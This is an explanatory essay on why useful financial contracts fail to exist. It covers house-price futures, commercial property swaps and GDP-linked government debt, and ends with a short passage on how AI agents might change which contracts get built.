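# Why Useful Financial Contracts Fail to Exist, and What This Says About Institutions Built by AI

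## What is a missing market, and how would we know that a contract is useful?

A financial contract can move a risk from someone it would hurt badly to someone who would hardly feel it. Fire insurance does this for houses, and futures contracts do it for wheat and oil. Economists call a market missing when some people would pay to shed a risk and others would accept it at that price, yet nobody trades a contract on it in useful amounts. These risks are often ordinary. Jason Furman, writing in 2008 for The Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, listed a fall in the value of the family home, outliving one's savings and a slump in a town's tax revenue. Economists have proposed contracts for many such risks, but exchanges and banks never offered most of them, and several that did reach the market found hardly any traders.

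### Contingent claims and complete markets

All these proposals rely on the contingent claim, a contract that pays if a stated event happens or pays an amount that depends on a measured number. William Sharpe's online text *Time-state Claims* explains the idea with an apple tree that will yield 63 apples next year if the weather is good and 48 if it is bad. The owner can sell certificates that each promise one apple in good weather, and others that each promise one in bad weather. If a good-weather certificate costs 0.285 of an apple today and a bad-weather one costs 0.665, the whole tree is worth just under 50 apples now. At these prices, anyone who fears bad weather can protect themselves by exchanging seven good-weather certificates for three bad-weather ones.

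In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu imagined an economy with a claim like this for every good, at every future date, in every possible state of the world. Everyone trades once, at the start, and afterwards only delivers or collects. Markets in such an economy are complete, and under standard assumptions the result is efficient, meaning that no further trade could make one person better off without making another worse off. Arrow then found a design that needs fewer contracts, which Michael Magill and Martine Quinzii describe in their introduction to *Incomplete Markets*. It uses securities that each pay one unit of income in one state, together with ordinary markets for goods once the state is known. With 1,000 goods and 1,000 possible states next year, the original scheme needs a million contracts and Arrow's needs 1,000 securities. But people must correctly foresee what goods will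 cost in every state, or they will arrange to have the wrong amount of income there.

Real markets are incomplete, and Magill and Quinzii trace this to two facts about people. They have limited time and ability to calculate, and they break promises when they gain by it. Someone must therefore monitor and enforce each contract, and a contract survives only if its benefits exceed the cost of doing so. Cheaper computing has loosened the limit on calculation, but Magill and Quinzii expect opportunism to remain unchanged. Arrow (1969) pointed out in *The Organization of Economic Activity* that two people also cannot contract on an event unless both can tell afterwards whether it happened. So complete markets are more a benchmark than a target, especially since Oliver Hart showed in 1975 that adding a single security can leave everyone worse off.

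### The contracts and the people who trade them

Insurance policies and company shares are both contingent claims. Most of the proposals that matter here, though, take the form of futures or swaps.

A futures contract is an exchange-traded agreement that fixes today the price at which two parties will deal at a later date. Suppose an exchange lists futures on an index of one region's income, now at 100, with each point worth $100. A shopkeeper whose takings follow the local economy sells one contract at 100. If the index is at 94 when the contract expires, the buyer owes the shopkeeper $600. If it is at 106, the shopkeeper owes $600 but can pay it from the proceeds of a good year. Nobody can deliver a region's income, so the loser pays the difference in money. This is called cash settlement, and it makes index-linked contracts possible, whose payments follow a published statistic. Since the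 loser may be tempted to walk away, the exchange takes a deposit, called margin, from each side and demands more from whichever side is losing as the price moves. A swap is an agreement to exchange one set of future payments for another, usually with no money changing hands at signing.

The shopkeeper is a hedger, someone who trades to reduce a risk they already carry. The buyer may be a speculator, who has no such risk and expects to profit from the price. A market maker often trades between them, offering to buy and to sell at any moment and earning the difference between the two prices. A market has liquidity when that difference is small and a large order barely moves the price. Intermediaries are the exchanges, banks, brokers and insurers that design, list or sell contracts. Basis risk is the risk left over because a contract's payment does not match the hedger's own loss. For example,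 the shop may lose its best customers in a year when the region as a whole prospers, and then the futures contract adds to the shopkeeper's loss.

### What sharing a risk is worth

Take two regions, North and South, with equal numbers of households. A household in either one earns $50,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of $5,000, so that income usually lands within $5,000 of the average in about two years out of three. Good years in the North have nothing to do with good years in the South. Now the regions swap half their incomes. Every household still averages $50,000, but the variance of its income (the standard deviation squared) becomes

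¼ × 5,000² + ¼ × 5,000² = ½ × 5,000².

The swap halves the variance and lowers the standard deviation from $5,000 to about $3,540. All of the improvement comes from years in which one region does better than the other. With a correlation of ρ between their incomes, the swap would leave (1 + ρ)/2 of the original variance, so at a correlation of 0.8 it would remove only a tenth.

To estimate how much a household would pay for this swap, economists often use a mean-variance model, in which the household values an uncertain income at its average minus a penalty proportional to its variance. As a share of income, the penalty is γ/2 times the variance of proportional income, where γ measures dislike of risk. With γ at 3, a common choice, the penalty before the swap is 1.5 × 0.1², or 1.5% of income, which is $750 a year. The swap halves the penalty, so the household would pay up to $375 a year to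 take part. Because the penalty depends on the square of the variation in income, the same household would pay at most $34 if regional incomes varied by 3% instead of 10%.

*Macro Markets and Financial Security* (Athanasoulis, Shiller and van Wincoop, 1999) applied this reasoning to whole countries. Robert Shiller had proposed "macro markets" for long-term claims on national income in 1993. Each claim would be like a share that pays a fixed fraction of a country's income as its dividend, and pension funds would trade the claims on behalf of their members. Two similar countries of equal size would in effect swap half their GDP, with neither paying a premium. If one country were large and the other small, the small country's residents would get better terms because its claims are scarce.

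Buying foreign shares would leave most of a household's wealth tied to wages at home, even if its share portfolio were perfectly diversified, because corporate profits make up less than a tenth of national income. Betting against domestic shares wouldn't do much to protect those wages either. Athanasoulis and colleagues cite estimates of the correlation between returns to labour and returns to domestic financial assets that range from −0.43 to 0.26, depending on the measure. Shares are therefore a bad cross-hedge (a stand-in for a contract on the risk itself) for wages.

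One study measured how much risk macro markets could remove. It subtracted the world's growth in income per person from each country's, then regressed the difference on thirteen variables that an investor could have known beforehand, including income level, fertility and school enrolment. It counted the growth that the regression didn't predict as risk. In data for 1955 to 1990, the unpredicted part of growth over 35 years had a standard deviation of 33% across 49 countries and 16.4% across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. An investor using the information available in 1955 would have expected Thailand to grow slightly less than Uruguay, but by 1990 Thailand's income per person had risen fivefold relative to Uruguay's.

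These figures measure the size of a risk but not what people would pay to be rid of it. *Growth Uncertainty and Risksharing* (Athanasoulis and van Wincoop, 1997) had already estimated that value with essentially the household formula above, taking half of γ times the fall in variance, averaged over the years of the horizon. With γ at 3 and a horizon of 35 years, sharing the risk was worth as much as a permanent rise in consumption of 6.6% for the 49 countries and 1.5% for the OECD group. The OECD gain is about a quarter as large because the group's standard deviation is about half as large and the gain depends on its square. The paper assumes a representative country of average riskiness, whose claims exchange one for one with claims on world income. It also assumes that all goods are tradable, that output does not respond to the insurance, and that no one defaults.

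Other economists find far smaller gains. *Commodity Trade and International Risk Sharing* (Cole and Obstfeld, 1991) estimates that a complete ban on international diversification would lose around 0.15% of output a year, and nothing under some assumptions about tastes and technology. This is partly because ordinary trade already provides insurance, since a country with a poor harvest can sell what it has at a higher price. But the bigger disagreement seems to be over how long shocks last. Athanasoulis and van Wincoop report an earlier calculation for 21 OECD countries, over 100 years and with the same γ, in which the gain is 5.6% if shocks to growth have a lasting effect on income and 0.1% if income gradually returns to its old trend. A few decades of annual data are not enough to tell which is right.

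Estimates of the gain from international risk sharing still vary widely in newer work. *International risk sharing and wealth allocation with higher order cumulants* (Corsetti, Lipińska and Lombardo, 2025) fits a model to 55 economies and finds a median gain of about 6% of permanent consumption, with most countries between 0.03% and 6.9%. When the model's countries are equal in size and have no preference for home-produced goods, the gain almost disappears.

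The regression approach doesn't require anyone to guess in advance whether shocks fade, but at 35 years the sample contains only one observation per country. Much of the gain also comes from the later years. Over ten years the OECD figure is only 0.45%, which Athanasoulis and van Wincoop call relatively small. A household in a rich country would have to hold the contract for decades to collect most of the benefit, and people in countries that did unexpectedly well would have to keep paying for just as long. Margin is meant to guarantee those payments, but young workers, who have the most future income to protect, have the least in their pension accounts to pledge.

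These gains are also measured before subtracting the cost of running the market. Athanasoulis and van Wincoop note that the entire American securities industry averaged 0.6% of GDP in the 1980s, which is surely more than one new market would cost. A gain of 1.5% is well above that figure but a gain of 0.15% is below it, so whether the world lacks a valuable contract on national income depends partly on how persistent shocks are, which remains unresolved.

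### A test of usefulness

To judge whether a contract is useful, we need to know who carries the risk now, who could carry it more cheaply, what the contract costs to run, and whether people who never trade it learn from its price. Running costs include measuring the index, enforcing payment and finding someone to take the other side. Similarly, the U.S. Code's *Findings and purpose* (2023) gives managing price risks and discovering prices as reasons futures trading matters to the public.

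The swap between North and South does well by this standard if it costs less than $375 per household. Each region is well placed to bear half of the other's risk because their bad years do not coincide, and a traded price for Northern income would help a firm decide where to build. The standard does not include trading volume or the intermediary's profit. A contract can earn its builder a good deal of money and still be socially thin, meaning that it moves little risk to those better able to bear it and yields little useful information.

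A contract may have no active market because no one has offered it, or because it was offered and trading stopped. In 1999, Athanasoulis and colleagues could find no case of anyone offering claims on national income. Futures on American consumer prices were launched by a New York exchange in 1985, but trading had almost stopped by 1986. A failed launch gives some evidence about demand, whereas a contract that no one has offered has no price history, so we cannot observe how volatile its price would be or how many people would want it.

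Neither case shows that something valuable is missing. Suppose the regional swap costs $50 per household to run, and incomes vary by only 3%. The $34 benefit does not cover the cost, so people are right to do without the contract. Arrow described transaction costs, which can hamper or block a market, as costs of running the economic system, and on that view they should be counted just like the cost of steel or labour. But these costs can change. Furman's paper for The Hamilton Project attributed some missing markets to tax rules and regulations that favour rival products, which a legislature can change. Better technology can lower other costs, so a contract that was not worth having in 1990 may be worth having now.

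AI agents are AI systems that take actions such as trading, negotiating or writing contracts for a person or firm. An AI-built institution is a market or set of contracts whose products, rules or liquidity these agents choose or manage. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to reduce the friction of trade and so move economies closer to Arrow and Debreu's model of complete markets, but they warn that an agent may misjudge what the person it acts for wants. If useful contracts have failed mainly because they were expensive to write, price and trade, agents should create many of them. If they failed because hedgers did not want them, because one side knew much more than the other, or because intermediaries earned more from something else, making contracts cheaper to create could leave the same gaps and add products of little social value.

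## Why have house-price contracts stayed small?

People have probably tried more often to create contracts on house prices than to fill any other missing market. Shiller (2008), in *Derivatives Markets for Home Prices*, valued American households' real estate at about $20 trillion, which was comparable to the stock market. Most owners also borrow to buy, and the Cleveland Fed (2007) pointed out that debt magnifies the effect of house prices on the owner's wealth. A family that puts $80,000 of savings into a $400,000 house loses all of those savings if the price falls by a fifth.

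### Agreeing on the price of houses

A measure of house prices that both sides of a contract will trust is hard to find. The simplest is the median price of the homes sold each month, but it changes with the mix of homes sold. Condominiums rose from 26.3% of home sales around Boston in 1998 to 49.5% in 2005, which could move the median even if every home kept its value. Shiller illustrated the problem by calculating a median share price for the companies in the S&P 500 share index, weighted by trading volume, much as American estate agents do for houses. This median's monthly changes had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the real index and were more than twice as variable.

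A hedonic index tries to correct for the mix by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as floor area or an extra bathroom, but the result can depend on which features its designer picks. Shiller mentions regressions in which air conditioning seemed to lower a house's value, apparently because expensive houses on the shore had sea breezes and did without it. As air conditioning spread, an index with this flaw could drift downwards for no real reason. Karl Case, the economist who developed the indices with Shiller, thought he could get any result he wanted from a hedonic index by choosing the features, which is a serious weakness when millions of dollars depend on it.

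Case and Shiller used a repeat-sales index instead, which compares each house only with itself. In its simplest form the method assumes that

log of sale price = quality of the house + level of the market + noise,

where quality stays fixed for each house and the market level is the same for every house that sells at a given date. Subtracting a house's earlier log price from its later one removes its quality and leaves the change in the market, plus noise. A regression then finds the market levels that come closest to fitting every pair of sales.

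Suppose house A sells in years 0 and 1, and its log price rises by 0.10. House B sells in years 1 and 2, and its log price also rises by 0.10. Together they imply a rise of 0.20, but house C sells in years 0 and 2 and its log price rises by only 0.17. The best fit is a rise of 0.09 in each year, which misses each house's rise by 0.01. If the index starts at 100, it reaches 109.4 in year 1 and 119.7 in year 2.

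The repeat-sales method suits settlement because nobody has discretion over which house features to include. It ignores every house that has sold only once, which critics called a waste of data. Shiller answers that futures exchanges do much the same with wheat, accepting only certain grades for delivery so that the price doesn't vary with the grade delivered. A bigger worry is that a house's quality can change between sales, so the value added by a new kitchen can be counted as a rise in the market.

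### The attempts to trade house prices

Case, Shiller and their colleague Allan Weiss began lobbying American exchanges in 1990, but the London Futures and Options Exchange (London FOX) acted first, opening futures on both houses and commercial property in 1991. Few people traded them. Traders inflated the trading volume with wash trades, sham deals that change nobody's position, and the markets closed in a scandal within months. Shiller does not regard this as a test of the idea because the market had so little time, but traders would have had no reason to fake volume if real orders had come in.

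In 1993 the Chicago Board of Trade surveyed potential traders by telephone about a similar contract. It found people willing to sell house-price futures but nobody willing to buy them, and dropped the plan. Case, Shiller and Weiss objected that the survey was bound to produce this result, because owners already know they have a risk to shed, whereas investors can't judge whether to buy until they see a price.

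Several firms then tried to sell house-price contracts to the public. In 2001 and 2002, the British bookmakers City Index and IG Index opened spread betting on house prices, in which a customer stakes a sum on each point that an index moves. Both markets had closed by 2004. Goldman Sachs listed warrants (a kind of option) on a British house-price index in 2003, but a year later the open positions would have hedged only about 100 houses. In the United States, the website HedgeStreet offered $10 bets on the direction of house prices from 2004. An owner who wanted to insure against a $40,000 loss would have needed thousands of these bets. The site soon replaced real trading with mock trading.

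The most serious attempt came in May 2006, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched futures and options on the Case-Shiller indices. It listed contracts for ten cities and for a composite of the ten, each worth $250 times the index and settled in cash. By late November 2007, traders had exchanged contracts covering $612 million of housing, but open interest, the value of contracts not yet closed or settled, had fallen to $49 million from a peak of $109 million that February. The exchange added contracts lasting up to five years, but the traders didn't return.

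In 2009 MacroMarkets, a firm that Shiller had co-founded and that had helped launch the Chicago futures, tried to reach people who would never open a futures account. Its MacroShares housing securities traded like ordinary shares and came in pairs, one that gained when the ten-city index rose and one that gained when it fell. Buyers paid in full at the start, so they faced no margin calls. But the firm could create the two securities only in equal numbers, so it needed equal demand for both. The securities attracted little money, and MacroMarkets closed them within about a year.

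The Chicago futures have barely survived. By 2012 they had a single market maker, John Dolan, who told Inman (2012) that they had started at "about the absolute worst moment in time" because prices went straight down afterwards. Dolan was still the only market maker about four years later, when the estate agent Seb Frey published a letter from him as *Investing in Home Price Futures* (2016). In it, Dolan described the contracts as very infrequently traded.

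CME Group's *CME Exchange Volume Report* shows that 253 housing contracts traded in the first eleven months of 2025, roughly one for each trading day. The exchange's most popular S&P 500 futures traded 34 million times in November alone. Four housing contracts traded in January 2026, according to CME Group (2026), and CME Group's *CME Exchange Open Interest Report* (2026) shows 88 still open. TradingView's *CME Metro Area Housing Index Futures (Nov 2026)* quotes the composite at 369.0, or $92,250 a contract, so the 88 cover about $8 million, the value of about twenty $400,000 houses. That may be an overestimate, since CME Group's *Housing and Real Estate Futures & Options* (2026), a daily bulletin for 6 February, lists no open housing contracts.

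The newest attempt uses event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event occurs. In January 2026 Parcl (2026), a company that publishes daily house-price indices, announced a partnership with the prediction market Polymarket to offer event contracts on house prices in major American cities. The Block's *Polymarket turns housing price indices into prediction markets via Parcl partnership* (2026) explains that traders could bet on whether a city's index will end a month, quarter or year higher or lower, or whether it will pass some threshold. An up-or-down contract pays the same for a fall of 1% as for a fall of 20%, so it matches an owner's loss badly. An owner could match the loss more closely by buying contracts at several thresholds, if enough people were willing to sell them.

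### Commercial property did better in Britain

British banks and investors built a much larger market in swaps on commercial property. Suppose a pension fund wants £10 million more exposure to property and an insurer wants £10 million less. A swap lets them do this without buying or selling buildings. For a year, the insurer pays the fund the return of a property index on that sum, and the fund pays the insurer a rate of interest plus or minus an agreed margin. If the index returns 8% and the fund owes 6%, the fund receives £200,000. If the index loses 5%, the fund pays the insurer that 5% as well as the 6%, a total of £1.1 million.

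*Real Estate Derivatives* (Cafoncelli, 2012), a master's thesis at Johns Hopkins University, puts British trading in property derivatives at £3.9 billion in 2006 and £7.2 billion in 2007. The financial crisis ended the growth, although contracts worth £4.23 billion were still outstanding in late 2011. Cafoncelli attributes the earlier success to demand from investors themselves, who had good reason to use swaps because buying a British building meant paying a 7.5% tax and another 3–5% in costs. Investors also agreed on one index, from the Investment Property Databank, which covered more than half of the market.

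The American version started in 2005 under a two-year agreement that gave Credit Suisse the exclusive right to offer swaps on the main commercial-property index. That index covered about 5% of a much larger and more varied market, so it tracked any particular investor's buildings less closely. There were only two or three trades in the first year, and Cafoncelli blames the lack of competition for unattractive prices. Six more banks joined in October 2006, but Cafoncelli estimates that the total was still only about $500 million by the end of 2007, in eight to twelve trades. Institutional Real Estate Americas' *Failure to Launch* puts the total at barely $3 billion after about three years. The deals were private, so neither figure can be exact.

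The exclusive licence clearly did some harm, but ending it didn't produce a large market. Futures on commercial property did no better. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed them in October 2007 for five American regions and four types of building, but later dropped them to concentrate on houses.

### A homeowner's hedge

Even if the Chicago contract traded freely, the way it works might make an owner hesitate. Suppose a family has a $400,000 house and a $320,000 mortgage, and their city's index and its futures price are both at 369, so each contract covers $92,250. Covering the full value of the house would take about 4.3 contracts, but the family can only trade whole ones, so they sell four, which cover $369,000. They then gain $1,000 for each point the index falls and pay $1,000 for each point it rises.

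| By the time the contracts expire | House | Four contracts | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and house both fall 20% | −$80,000 | +$73,800 | −$6,200 |
| Index and house both rise 10% | +$40,000 | −$36,900 | +$3,100 |
| Index falls 5%, house falls 15% | −$60,000 | +$18,450 | −$41,550 |
| Index rises 10%, house stays level | $0 | −$36,900 | −$36,900 |

If the house and the index fall together, the hedge saves nearly all of the family's $80,000. If they rise together, the family is slightly better off on paper but has to find $36,900 in cash. The exchange demands more margin as the futures price rises, while the family's gain is tied up in the house. They could borrow against the house, at a cost. If they can't pay, their broker closes the position, leaving them unprotected if prices then fall.

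The last two rows of the table show basis risk. The index is an average over a whole metropolitan area, and one house can do much worse than its city because a nearby factory closes or a damp problem is discovered. Many owners also have no contract for their own city. Seattle, for example, isn't one of the ten cities, so an owner there would have to use the composite or another city's index. REI INK (2026) reported that prices in Seattle fell 2.3% in the year to April 2026, while prices in Chicago rose 6.5%.

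Shiller hoped that companies would use the futures to back simpler products, such as insurance on the value of a home. An insurer with thousands of policies could meet margin calls that would ruin a family, and price changes specific to individual houses would partly cancel out across its policies. But the insurer would need to find buyers for a large volume of futures.

### Why buyers stay away when prices are about to fall

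If investors learn that a company will be worth 10% less next year, its share price drops at once, but house prices adjust much more slowly. Case and Shiller found in 1989 that they could forecast about half of the variation in the next year's change in their indices. Buying, holding and selling houses costs too much for professionals to profit easily from such forecasts, so a widely expected fall may still take years to happen.

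The price of a futures contract has to allow for that fall from the start. Suppose the index is at 369 and most people expect it to lose 10% in a year. Nobody will buy at 369, and the price settles near 332. If the family sells four contracts at 332 and the index then falls by 20%, they collect about $37,000 against a loss of $80,000 on the house. If prices don't fall at all, they pay out about $37,000 with no gain on the house to offset it. They end up roughly $40,000 poorer either way. The contract protects them from losing more than the expected 10%, but they give up any chance of losing less.

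Shiller suspects that many people can't bear to make this trade. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, someone facing a loss will take a large gamble for a chance to avoid it. Regret may add to the reluctance, since hedging means admitting that the money is gone. Owners seem to behave this way when they sell. David Genesove and Christopher Mayer found that owners of Boston condominiums held out longer if they had bought when prices were higher. Shiller and Case also asked recent buyers who had struggled to sell their previous home why they hadn't cut the price. Only 27 people answered. A third thought the house was worth more than anyone would pay, and another third said they couldn't afford to sell for less. Shiller counts both answers as consistent with regret, but people who owe more than their house would fetch may really be unable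 to afford a lower price.

When British house prices began to fall in 2004, John Austin, who ran property betting at IG Index, told Shiller that the firm was getting only "one-way sentiment". Shiller interprets this to mean that some customers would have bet on a fall if the quoted price had been close to the current index, and others would have bet on a rise if it had been well below the index, but few were willing to bet at a price in between.

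Market makers can't easily make up for a shortage of buyers. A dealer who buys share futures from a hedger can short the underlying shares and carry almost no risk. Nobody can sell short a cross-section of Chicago's houses, so a dealer who buys house-price futures has to keep the risk until another buyer appears. Dolan's letter describes a case in San Francisco, where futures prices had dropped further than in any other city. Dolan thought the reason might be one hedger who wanted to sell more than Dolan, "as the last buyer", could buy.

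### Weighing the explanations

Shiller thought regret was too weak to explain the lack of trade, because sales of actual houses typically fall by no more than 40% in a downturn, and a futures market that lost 40% of its potential volume would still be huge. The comparison isn't very convincing, since people often have to move house but nobody has to hedge. The timing is better evidence against regret. British spread betting was already small while prices were booming, and the Chicago contracts stayed tiny through the long American recovery after 2012. Their failure to grow during that recovery also means that the unlucky launch in 2006 can't explain much of what has happened since.

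A different theory is that owners don't need the contract. Someone who plans to stay put has little reason to care what the house would sell for, and owning it already protects them against rising rents. Shiller replied that many people are exposed to changes in house prices, including owners close to retirement, families about to move to a more expensive city, builders, and mortgage insurers. Few of them have ever tried to hedge that risk. Austin told Shiller that virtually all of IG Index's customers were betting for fun, though the firm had never advertised the bets as a hedge.

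Shiller blamed mostly illiquidity. Institutions that considered large orders in Chicago found wide gaps between the buying and selling prices and only small amounts on offer, and one investor decided to wait a year and look again. Shiller compared a new market to a nightclub, which people avoid when it is empty, and expected this one to fill up in time. He had a business interest in the Chicago futures, which may have encouraged some optimism in 2008. The market has not filled up, and in *A 30-Year Perspective on Property Derivatives* (2020), Fabozzi, Shiller and Tunaru still called housing the largest spot market in the world without a developed derivative contract. They attribute this to obstacles that better contracts could help to overcome, and they offer their review as a guide to designing them.

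A shortage of buyers fits the history of these contracts better than any one of Shiller's three explanations does. The Chicago Board of Trade heard from sellers but no buyers in 1993, IG Index had customers on only one side in 2004, and Dolan couldn't absorb a single hedger's orders in 2016. The British swaps grew when some institutions wanted more property and others wanted less. At least part of the illiquidity in Chicago probably came from this imbalance, because dealers won't quote good prices for a risk they can't pass on.

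Renters who hope to buy a home later are natural buyers of house-price futures, because the contracts would compensate them if prices rose. But they tend to be young and have little money to put up as margin. Pension funds have the money, and might have bought if they could have traded large amounts at a fair price. Nobody has tested this by paying several well-funded dealers to quote prices for a number of years, so more financial support at the start might have helped the market grow.

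## What happened to contracts on GDP and inflation?

House-price contracts stayed small partly because few investors wanted to buy them. Governments could be large suppliers of contracts on GDP and consumer prices, but housing has no comparable supplier. A government collects more tax when national income or prices rise, so it can afford to promise investors more in those years. Many governments have issued bonds that pay more when consumer prices rise, and investors hold trillions of dollars of them. Hardly any have issued bonds tied to GDP, except to creditors they had already failed to pay. Exchanges and banks have also launched futures and options on both statistics, with little success.

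### Debt that costs less in a recession

A government that has issued ordinary bonds owes the same interest whether its economy grows or shrinks. When a recession cuts its tax revenue, the government may have to borrow on worse terms or cut spending just as unemployment rises. With GDP-linked bonds, the interest bill would fall along with the revenue.

Suppose a government's debt and its country's annual GDP are both 100, and GDP then falls by 2%. With ordinary bonds at 4%, the government still owes 4 in interest, and its debt is now 102% of GDP. Money and Banking, an economics blog, compares two kinds of GDP-linked bond. If the coupon (the yearly interest payment) equals the growth rate plus two percentage points, the government pays no interest, but its debt still rises to 102% of GDP. If the principal is linked to GDP instead, the government still pays interest, but its debt falls to 98,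 which keeps it at 100% of GDP.

Borensztein and Mauro (2004), in *The case for GDP-indexed bonds*, simulated the effects of linking government bonds to GDP, under different assumptions about how governments set their budgets. They found that linked bonds could make default crises much less likely and spare governments from tightening their budgets in bad times. *GDP Indexed Bonds* (2005), a United Nations paper, cites their estimate that Mexico, whose economy shrank by about 6% in 1995, would have saved about 1.6% of GDP in interest during that crisis if half of its debt had been linked to GDP growth. Mexico would have paid more than usual in good years, which the United Nations paper also counts as a benefit because it would discourage governments from overspending in a boom.

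Investors would want a premium for taking on this risk. *Reviving the Case for GDP-Indexed Bonds*, which made the same argument in 2002, predicted that the premium would be small. Growth rates in different countries don't move closely together, so a fund holding many countries' bonds could diversify away most of the risk, as North and South did by swapping incomes.

The case for the bonds weakens quickly as the premium rises. A country that links debt worth half its GDP and pays an extra percentage point on it loses 0.5% of GDP every year. That is about a third of the gain that Athanasoulis and van Wincoop estimated for rich countries over 35 years, and a three-point premium would cancel the whole gain. Investors would receive the money, so the world as a whole would not lose it, but a government has no reason to issue bonds on those terms.

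In *The Case for Trills* (2009), Kamstra and Shiller proposed that the United States government itself sell claims like those in Shiller's macro markets. Each claim, called a trill, would pay one-trillionth of American GDP a year, which The New Republic put at about $14.40 at the time. If GDP fell by 2%, the government would owe 29 cents less on each trill at a time when it was also collecting less tax.

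A trill would be hard to price because small changes in expected growth have a large effect on its value. A payment that grows at a steady rate forever is worth next year's payment divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate. If investors want 6% and expect GDP to grow by 4%, a trill is worth $14.40 ÷ 0.02, or $720. If they expect 5%, it is worth $1,440. The United States, which has never issued a trill, also needs this insurance less than Mexico did, because investors tend to buy its ordinary bonds in a crisis, making its borrowing cheaper.

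SUERF (2023), a European network of economists and central bankers, lists several explanations for the rarity of GDP-linked debt. Novel contracts are hard to price and resell. Investors who don't trust their own forecasts may offer a low price to be safe. A government might also manipulate the data that determine its payments, or issue the debt only when it privately expects slow growth. Economists have had little chance to test these explanations because few governments have issued such debt.

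### The warrants of Argentina, Greece and Ukraine

Portugal has sold savings certificates with a growth-linked bonus to its own households, but most GDP-linked contracts have come out of debt crises. These were GDP warrants, which pay extra if the economy does well. Bloomberg, cited in the Greek newspaper To Vima, described them as a "sweetener" for creditors who had to accept losses on their old bonds. A warrant protects the issuer less than a GDP-linked bond would, because in a recession the warrant pays nothing but the government still owes fixed interest on all its other debt.

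Argentina attached warrants to the bonds it gave creditors in 2005, in a deal that repaid about 30 cents on the dollar. The contract set a path for GDP that rose by a little over 4% in 2005 and by 3% a year from 2015. Argentina owed the warrant holders a combined 5% of the gap between actual GDP and the path for any year in which GDP was above the path and had grown faster than it. The payments would end once each warrant had paid a total of 48 cents per dollar of face value.

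Investors at first gave Argentina's GDP warrants little thought. Euromoney's *Argentine GDP warrants*, which recommended them as one of the trades of 2006, put their initial market value at around 2 cents each. Argentina's economy then grew by about 8% or more a year until 2007, and by 2012 the warrants had paid out several times that price.

Ricci, Chamon and Costa (2008), in *Is There a Novelty Premium on New Financial Instruments?*, tried to measure how underpriced the warrants had been. They simulated many possible paths for the economy, calculated the average value of the payments, and worked out how much higher a return the warrants offered than Argentina's standard bonds. This premium fell by about six percentage points between December 2005 and July 2007. A difference of that size has a large effect on price. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $46 to an investor who wants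 8% a year but only $27 to one who wants 14%.

Some of the premium was probably a charge for novelty, as the paper's title suggests. But Euromoney later wrote that the price was also low because many bondholders sold their warrants at about the same time, when the warrants first began to trade separately from the bonds. The estimate also depends on the growth forecasts used in the simulation, and investors who expected slower growth would have seen less of a bargain.

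*The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments* applied one method to the warrants of Argentina, Greece and Ukraine and found a high premium that persisted. This suggests that novelty was not the main problem, because a premium for novelty should fade as investors gain experience. The part of the premium that compensated investors for illiquidity was also larger and less stable than on the same governments' ordinary bonds. The early hope of a small premium now looks optimistic, though all three governments had recently defaulted or restructured their debts, and a government with good credit might pay much less.

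The dispute over Argentina's statistics began in 2007, when the government started interfering with the national statistics agency. Official inflation was far below private estimates. Statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting inflation from growth in money terms, so understating inflation tended to overstate growth and increase what Argentina owed on the warrants. Economists had worried that governments would understate growth to save money, but Argentina's leaders apparently cared more about looking successful.

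In 2014 the agency replaced its old GDP series, which used 1993 prices, with one based on 2004 prices. Estimated growth in 2013 was about 3.0% under the new series, compared with nearly 5% under the old one. The warrants required growth of about 3.2% for a payment, so Argentina announced that it owed nothing for the year. GDP was still well above the path, and a slightly higher growth figure would have triggered a payment of billions of dollars.

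Holders sued in London and New York. The contract included a rule for adjusting the path if the base year changed, and in 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina had applied it incorrectly. The court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion on the euro warrants, and Argentina lost its appeal. In 2024, ten years after the payment was due, a New York judge dismissed a claim over a very similar promise because the investors had not followed the contract's procedure for bringing a lawsuit.

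Greece issued GDP-linked securities with a face value of €62 billion in 2012, according to *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Greece. The securities could pay at most 1% of face value in any year, and only if GDP had passed a set level and was growing faster than a set rate. According to the English judgment in the case, *Hellenic Republic v Wilmington* (Bright, 2026), the offering documents warned that a market might never develop. The securities did trade on the Bank of Greece's electronic market until August 2019, and only elsewhere after that.

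The contract allowed Greece to buy back the securities at any time after 1 January 2020, at the average of the buying and selling prices quoted over 30 trading days. Greece did so in 2025, paying €252.28 per 1,000 securities. The quotes came mainly from two Greek banks, and some investors argued that the true market price was much higher. Bright ruled for Greece in May 2026, holding that the formula applied even if its result differed from the market price. Bright also accepted an expert's evidence that the few confirmed trades were at similar prices.

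Proto Thema, a Greek news outlet, put Greece's gain from buying the contracts back early at €219 million. The buyback clause was good for Greece, but it shows why investors might pay little for such a contract. Investors had gone years without a payment while growth was weak, and Greece could end the deal once its economy recovered, at a price taken from a market with very little trading.

Ukraine's warrants, issued in 2015, had the most generous formula. They paid nothing on the first 3% of annual growth, 15% of the value of any growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of growth above 4%. Suppose GDP is $200 billion and grows by 6%. The growth between 3% and 4% is worth $2 billion, of which holders get $300 million. The growth between 4% and 6% is worth $4 billion, of which they get $1.6 billion. Ukraine would owe $1.9 billion for that one year, on warrants whose total face value was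 $2.6 billion when it retired them. If the economy grew by 4% instead, it would owe only $300 million.

The formula compared each year only with the one before. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 30% in 2022 because of Russia's invasion, then grew by more than 5% in 2023 from that lower level. That growth triggered a payment due in 2025, although the country was still at war and far poorer than in 2021. Ukraine did not pay. UNN's *Lengthy negotiations concluded* reports that Ukraine had left the warrants out of its $20 billion debt restructuring in 2024 because of their complex structure. Ukraine then had to negotiate separately with a group that included the hedge funds Aurelius and VR Capital.

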